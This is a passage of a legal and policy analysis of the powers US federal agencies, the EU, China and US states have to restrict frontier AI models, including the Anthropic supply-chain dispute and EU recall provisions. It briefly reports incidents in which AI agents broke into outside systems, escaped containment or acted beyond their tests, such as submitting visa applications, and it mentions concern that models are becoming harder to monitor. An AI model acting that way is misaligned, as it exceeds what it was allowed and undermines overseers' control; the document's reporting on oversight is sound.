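Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on social media. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its leaders. Trump did not say at the time what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It appears to rest on the president's authority to organise his own officials rather than on any statute that gives it power over companies. If so, it can coordinate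 and persuade, but it could compel anyone only through the legal powers of its members' agencies.

The Force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It had already taken its first "action" after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), though it has no known power to punish.

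On 3 December the Force met the accord's signatories, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, and they agreed dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House says the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

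A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board committee, so the audit gives the government no say over a release. The promise might still acquire some legal force, because the FTC can sue companies that deceive the public, including a developer that advertised an audit it never held. Such a suit would punish the false statement without making the model's release subject to government approval.

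Changes at the government's own testing centre bear more directly on whether testing has become approval. The June order gave no role to CAISI, which has tested models for the Commerce Department since the Biden administration. Axios reports that while the White House was working on the order, CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements with developers. The centre has since been given a new name that features "super intelligence", and in the autumn the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Developers used to deal with technical staff who worked at some distance from the president. If a political office now receives the results first, it is harder for developers to treat a tester's suggestion to wait another week as merely technical.

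### A request or a requirement?

Conner and the Center for American Progress both call the result de facto licensing. The argument starts with Anthropic, which by officials' account refused a request and then lost both its models to the export order. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. No court had ruled on whether Commerce could use export controls this way, and the same legal theory would have covered OpenAI's model. A company in that position has little reason to risk refusing a request, even one described as voluntary.

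The White House replies that it does not approve releases. The order's disclaimer supports that, and so does the administration's general attitude. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing of the accord, the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public over safety concerns before the order existed, so limiting a first release was already an industry practice when the government requested it. The NSA may also know of attacks that a developer has never seen. If criminals used a new model to break into a hospital, the model's developer would much rather have shown it to the government first. The Business Software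 Alliance, a trade body that represents major AI developers, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach" in a statement quoted by TechTarget.

These reasons are plausible, and they make OpenAI's compliance weak evidence either way, because a company would comply whether it agreed with the request or was afraid to refuse it.

American courts have faced a similar problem with informal pressure on speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the National Rifle Association to proceed with its claim that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers to drop the group. The Court drew on factors that lower courts had developed to distinguish persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the target, whether the target took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. It is unclear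 whether releasing a model counts as speech, so the case is only a guide here. For a model release, it also makes sense to ask whether the company could have gone ahead on its planned date without anyone's consent.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed. Officials clearly had a relevant power and were using it on a competitor that same day. Fable 5 was publicly offline, so no one needed to mention consequences. The reported clearance in July also suggests that OpenAI was waiting for approval, though it may have waited for test results out of prudence and reporters may have called that clearance. The wording of the request and OpenAI's private view of it would be better evidence, but neither is public. On balance, the episode looks closer to a requirement than to a request. That conclusion would be much weaker if OpenAI had planned a limited preview anyway.

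The case that voluntary testing has become government approval is stronger for Anthropic, which promised to cooperate on future release protocols. The stated penalty for breaking that promise is the return of the export controls. This condition binds only Anthropic, and there is still little evidence that the framework works as an approval system for developers who have had no such dealings with Commerce.

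If the present arrangement is licensing, it lacks most of what makes a licence useful to its holder. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, get a decision and challenge it. Clearance under this arrangement may not even protect the company afterwards. If the government did approve Fable 5 before its launch, as a person close to Anthropic told Reuters, the approval protected the company for only three days. Bills that would write approval into law would at least require Congress to define what protection it gives.

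The administration could answer much of the criticism without publishing any tests. The Commerce Department could state in writing that it will not use export controls to punish a developer for declining a review or for releasing a model after the 30 days are up. If a developer then released a model over an official's objection and suffered no consequences, that would be better evidence that the scheme is voluntary than any disclaimer.

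## Which other powers could the US government use, and what limits them?

Export control law is one of several laws that a president or cabinet secretary could use against a frontier developer without further action by Congress. Congress wrote the others for wartime production, foreign emergencies, government purchasing and sabotaged equipment, and officials have already used each of them on AI in some form. Most can cost a developer money or force it to hand over information, but few give the government a lawful way to keep a finished model from American customers.

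### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The president can make a company accept government orders and fill them first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. A separate provision lets the president demand information, for example to study whether American industry can meet the military's needs. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

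President Biden used the information power on AI in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. Officials could learn that a model had done alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge, but the order gave them no power to delay the model's release. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

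In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the stronger part of the act against Anthropic, which was refusing to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude. He warned that he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to serve the Pentagon without those limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He never did, and it might not have worked. Under Commerce's rules for priority orders, a supplier may turn down a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale or who orders something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have said that its usage limits were regular terms and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery.

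The allocation power comes closest to letting the government stop a model. A president could assign so much computing capacity to military work that a developer had too little left for a training run. The act allows control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and if the military's needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Advanced AI chips might meet that test. But a president who took the chips and left them idle would struggle to explain how that promoted defence production. The act is therefore better suited to learning about a model or using it than to shutting it down.

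### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Congress intended the act as a narrower peacetime substitute for a First World War statute, and presidents have used it mostly to impose sanctions.

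On AI, the government has so far aimed the act at foreigners' access to money and computing. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that train models above set computing thresholds. In January 2024 Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who train models that could help with cyberattacks. Neither measure restricted an American developer's own model.

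In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the president's power under the act to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. The decision does not affect bans, because the act expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. A court would therefore probably strike down a presidential fee on every question foreigners put to an American model, but an order forbidding American companies to sell access to users in China would have a much stronger legal basis.

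A ban would still have to get past an exemption in the act, which stops the president from directly or indirectly restricting trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer would argue that a chatbot's answers, and perhaps its weights, are also information. The government would argue that it was restricting a tool for finding security flaws, whatever form the tool's output took.

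The act does not cover an American company's dealings with American customers unless a foreign interest is involved. The government could argue that a developer's foreign shareholders are such an interest, but by that reasoning a declared emergency would put much of American business under presidential control. An emergency order that banned only foreign users might still cut off everyone, as the June export order did.

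### Procurement conditions

Like any large customer, the government can choose its suppliers and set terms. Federal purchasing laws are meant mainly to secure good value and fair competition, but they also allow the government to pursue policy goals through its purchases. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

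A purchasing condition can't keep a model off the market, since a developer who dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Its influence grows with the government's share of the developer's revenue. It also doesn't necessarily make models safer. Hegseth's clause, for example, required suppliers to give up restrictions that some of them had adopted for safety reasons.

The main constitutional limit is that the government may not use a contract to control what a supplier says outside it. Officials have wide freedom within the contract, and if the Pentagon had merely stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue.

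### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Talks about a wider deployment began that autumn, and the Pentagon asked that Claude be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

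At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

The designation is best dated to 3 March, when Hegseth made the formal determination. Anthropic received notice the next day. Some accounts do date it to March, but others, including the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, date it to February, when it was announced. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out at the time, in the law firm note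 *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, that neither post cited any legal authority.

It rested on two statutes. According to Lawfare, section 3252 of title 10 originated in a cyberattack in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology that the government buys.

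Under section 3252, Hegseth excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Under section 4713, he excluded Claude from the Pentagon's information systems and from contractors' work on them. Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove it. Neither designation stops a bank, a hospital or a private citizen from using Claude, and neither covers a defence contractor's unrelated business. In his post, Hegseth went much further and forbade anyone who did business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

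The posts had effects before any judge could review them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about doing business with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its revenue grew in the spring, but by then a court had suspended most of the measures.

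Anthropic had to sue in two places, because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that officials had skipped required steps and had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In the Pentagon's four-page risk memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, on 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said that "we are very close here".

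The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. On this reading, Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply to arrange, operate or control something with skill. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had in mind deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", and warned that any contractor able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon disliked would now count as a risk.

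The courts disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently. A statute about "any person" who may "manipulate" a product is easier to apply to an American supplier with a contract dispute than one about an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system. Henderson still has a good argument, since judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, which here include sabotage and malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

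The rulings conflict more directly on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, according to the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The chronology partly supports that view, because Hegseth made his threat before Amodei publicly refused and tied the threat to the "all lawful uses" clause. Lin pointed out that the dispute was already in the newspapers by then, and that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic in the preceding two years. The memo's complaints about the press are hard to explain if speech played no part, but they don't show that speech was the main reason.

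The section 4713 designation therefore remains in force, while Lin's ruling blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider orders. Axios expected the government to appeal against her decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

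If the September ruling stands, a developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon has a reason to drop its usage limits before negotiations start. If it keeps them, it could lose contractors' business as well as the Pentagon's, even if it has hidden nothing.

### Export controls on published weights

Lutnick's June order concerned models that Anthropic kept on its own or its cloud providers' computers. Published weights are much harder for Commerce to control, because its export regulations exclude most software and technology that anyone may obtain without restriction. The exclusion protects libraries, journals, university teaching and open-source programming. Once a developer has put a model's weights online for everyone, sending them to China generally does not count as an export under the regulations.

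In January 2025 Commerce adopted a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Commerce could narrow the exclusion. It did so in 2020 for files that let a machine produce a gun, and posting those files online now requires a licence. A similar rule for weights could stop an American company from publishing them, though the company could still use the model and sell hosted access to it in the United States. The rule would have to be in force before the weights were published. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at particular chokepoints.

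American export rules also don't prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing its own weights in China. A president would need a power over imports to keep those weights out of the United States, but the emergency economic powers act protects both incoming and outgoing information.

### What a court could review

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. If a president used the Defense Production Act to require a licence for every large training run, a court would probably find that the act's references to orders, allocation and information do not clearly grant that power. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval system for AI. How the doctrine applies to foreign emergencies is less certain.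 Only three of the six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority relied on it, and the other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If someone challenged another order like Lutnick's, a judge would decide independently whether Congress let Commerce control a technology that had not gone through the identification process in section 4817. The judge might still give Commerce some deference on the meaning of "release", because Commerce's own regulations define the word. But judges withhold this deference when a new interpretation unfairly surprises people, and Commerce's published advice on cloud computing suggested the opposite interpretation.

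Getting a judge to consider such arguments is harder in export cases. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Lin used that law to strike down the section 3252 designation as arbitrary, citing the thin record and the government's shifting explanations. A court could not have used it to examine whether Lutnick had good evidence about Fable 5. Anthropic or its customers could still have argued that he violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded his statutory power, but courts rarely accept the second argument. An export order based on a weak reading of the law can therefore survive because there are few ways to challenge it.

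Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, applies even where the Administrative Procedure Act does not. Before the government labels an American company a security risk, the company is normally entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, unless the matter is urgent. In Anthropic's case, Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. An exchange of letters could have resolved this concern before the designation. By the summer, the government's lawyers had dropped the claim and were arguing instead that a future version might contain hidden faults.

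The D.C. Circuit panel found no constitutional violation in the section 4713 case, so the two courts differ here as well. In April the same court had refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. It weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges interfere with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. Even a company that wins on procedure may gain little at first. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given the Chinese sensor maker Hesai a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company, but it left the listing in place while officials reconsidered.

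### Are model weights speech?

Free speech law matters most when a government wants to stop a developer from publishing model weights. If weights are speech, requiring the developer to get permission before publishing them is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion.

One argument for First Amendment protection is that model weights are information, and the Supreme Court has said that creating and spreading information is speech. Researchers publish weights, much as they would publish data, so that others can study how a model works. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case, federal judges gave computer source code First Amendment protection. A developer might add that the weights reflect the developer's choices about what the model should say or refuse to say.

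The main argument against First Amendment protection for weights is that nobody reads them. Source code can explain an idea to another programmer, but hundreds of billions of numbers mean nothing to a person until a computer runs them. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect the algorithms used to build a model but probably not its weights. They think the text people produce with a model is probably protected too, which complicates any rule against the weights because it would also restrict that text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the status of weights as unsettled. Publishing weights for other researchers seems to have a stronger claim to protection than selling hosted access to a coding tool.

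A licensing law might survive even if weights are speech. Courts are more lenient towards laws that regulate what something does, regardless of any message it conveys. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. The Supreme Court was similarly lenient in 2025, when it upheld on national security grounds the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A licence based on a model's measured ability to attack power grids would fit this reasoning well, but one based on whether its political answers pleased an official would not.

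The licence would also need fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court accepted advance approval only if the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film and prove its case there. Mark and Scher expect an AI approval system to meet this standard for administrative licences. They are less confident about classifying AI research, which faces a stricter test because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The unpublished testing framework of August 2026 would do badly under *Freedman* if the government made it compulsory, since the order behind it sets no standard for approval and provides no route of appeal. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights count as speech. Deadlines and a quick hearing would be a small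 burden on the government compared with losing the whole system in court.

The table compares the powers as they stand and includes the June export order for reference. The speeds are rough estimates, and "legal risk" means the chance that a court would rule against the government.

| Power | Speed | Reach | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: demand for information | Weeks | Any developer; does not stop a model | Low for a study of industry, higher for permanent reporting |
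| Defense Production Act: priority orders and allocation | Days to weeks | Could compel service or divert chips | High if the aim is to stop a model |
| Emergency economic powers | Days, once the president declares an emergency | Foreign users and transactions; perhaps everyone if a company can't separate them | Moderate; the exemption for information is the main obstacle |
| Procurement condition | The next contract or renewal | Sales to the government | Low, unless it punishes outside speech |
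| Supply chain designation | Days | Government systems and contractors' work on them | Unsettled while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
| Export order on a hosted model | Hours | Foreign users; everyone, in June 2026 | High on the meaning of "export", but hard to bring before a judge |
| Export control on publishing weights | Months, if Commerce must amend its rules | American developers before publication; no copies already downloaded | High, mainly because of free speech |

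## What powers do the European Union, China and US states have?

The US federal government has had to adapt older laws to restrict AI models. The European Union wrote a recall power into its AI Act of 2024, and China makes companies pass a review before they offer a chatbot to the public. The American states with laws on frontier models rely almost entirely on disclosure.

### The European Union: from alert to recall

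The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models as posing it. The Commission's AI Office does most of the supervision, with advice from a Board of member states' representatives and a scientific panel of independent experts.

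Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional model that turned out to be able to attack water plants, offers it to Europeans through hosted access, and the panel reads the outside researcher's findings. *Article 90*, published by the European Commission, allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (reproduced by Springlex, 2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to agree. An alert doesn't oblige anyone to act, and the AI Office can act without one.

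The European Commission would probably begin by asking for Heron's test results. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The demand must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline set by the Commission.

If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk directly, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the Board. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets it use outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets rules for these tests, also lets officials ask for the model's weights and all the access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn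 what questions they asked.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission make three kinds of request. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with basic duties such as documentation. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which requires no particular finding, only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately, so a court would probably expect evidence at least as good as for a milder measure.

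Heron's developer might avoid a recall by offering a filter that blocks work on industrial control software. Under Article 93, the Commission can make such a commitment binding and close the matter. Anthropic got its models back in June on somewhat similar terms. Article 93 covers only measures that address a systemic risk, so the Commission would find it hard to use the article to obtain computing power for government research.

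If talks fail, the Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model, which stops further supply, or to recall it, which also covers copies and services customers already have. For a hosted model, either would mostly mean cutting off users in Europe, and the developer could keep serving users elsewhere.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 93 request. The maximum is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and let it see the evidence, with some limits on confidential material.

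The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It can also review all the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wanted to keep Heron online would have to ask the court for a temporary order. Another recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules where needed. Those rules normally allow at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases.

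This route would probably take months. The July regulation adds a faster one, interim measures, which let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. If Heron's developer had tested carefully and reported everything, the danger to water plants alone might not justify interim measures. The regulation sets no maximum length for them.

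The legal basis for the faster route may also be weak, though no court has ruled on it. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and neither mentions emergency bans. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the EU's legislature never granted, much as critics of the June order argued that the US Commerce Department had read export law too broadly. The Commission could reply that it needs interim measures to make its recall power effective.

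### What the Commission has used so far

Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus changed other parts of the Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. It did not change the powers to demand information, evaluate models and order recalls. The Commission's current text marks the passages that the Omnibus amended, and none are in Articles 91 to 93.

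The Commission has used the first of these powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers formal information requests, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, as Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It then sought information from OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

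The scientific panel contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, state whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

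In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal proceedings, which must precede any fine, that month, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has announced no qualified alert, compulsory evaluation, recall or fine under these provisions. In September, however, its spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls "in extreme cases" when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

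This slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission says it prefers technical talks with developers and would use its formal powers when talks can't resolve a problem. The Commission may also have too few staff to move faster. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. With so few evaluators, the Commission has to rely heavily on developers' own accounts of their models.

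The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also raise a legal problem because they happened during testing. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so lawyers quoted in the press think it doesn't cover the incidents. The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

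The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This might help the Commission, since the agents reached real companies' systems. But the Act's drafters were thinking of planned trials, and an escape from a closed test is hard to describe as one. Even if the Commission is right about developers' duties, a recall would do little about a model that nobody has released. The power to demand risk reduction looks more useful, because its wording does not refer to the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems. Pandit also warned that a developer facing a market restriction could say it had shut down the offending model and moved to another.

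### China: approval before public release

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category officials interpret broadly, must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

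The company first tests its model against a national standard and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with information about its training data and blocked keywords. Provincial officials run their own tests and pass the file to the central regulator, which gives the service a filing number if it is satisfied. Companies whose products only call another firm's approved model go through a simpler local registration. A company can't lawfully launch a covered service without the required filing, so the system works much like licensing. The CAC had listed 302 approved services by the end of 2024.

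The assessment is mostly about content. The standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, infringement of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones, so a model that refuses to discuss Chinese history at all could fail.

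Heron might well pass these tests, which would catch a model that insulted the Communist Party much more reliably than one that could plan an attack on a water plant. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't cover a laboratory's internal use of a dangerous model.

Once a service is released, officials can inspect it and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report the matter. Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. In 2024, for example, officials in Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's text generation for 15 days after it produced prohibited material. The CAC can also have foreign services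 blocked. China's cybersecurity and data laws allow heavier penalties, including closing a website or revoking a business licence.

A company can ask a higher authority to reconsider an order and can then sue. But it will need the same regulator's approval for its next model, which discourages it from doing either.

Chinese officials have also addressed catastrophic risk, though mostly in guidance. A non-binding governance framework published under the CAC's direction in September 2025 covers loss of control over AI and its misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks but do not create an approval process for dangerous capabilities.

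China may extend its rules to training and internal use, which the 2023 rules largely leave out. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems' whole life cycle, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The announcement gave officials no new power to stop a model, and a voluntary standard would matter much less than a law that made compliance a condition of training or release.

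### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

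The definition of an incident is narrow, covering events such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control that injures someone. If an outside researcher showed that Heron can attack water plants, but no one had used it to do so, that would probably not count. The developer might have to revise its published framework, but it could keep Heron online in the meantime. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for a company of this size.

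New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

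Audits would address a weakness in the other two laws, which rely on developers to describe their own conduct accurately. An auditor might discover that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run. Even so, none of the three laws requires developers to get approval for a model or lets an official order one off the market. A state attorney general might ask a court to stop a company from misleading consumers, but the case would concern the company's statements rather than the model's abilities.

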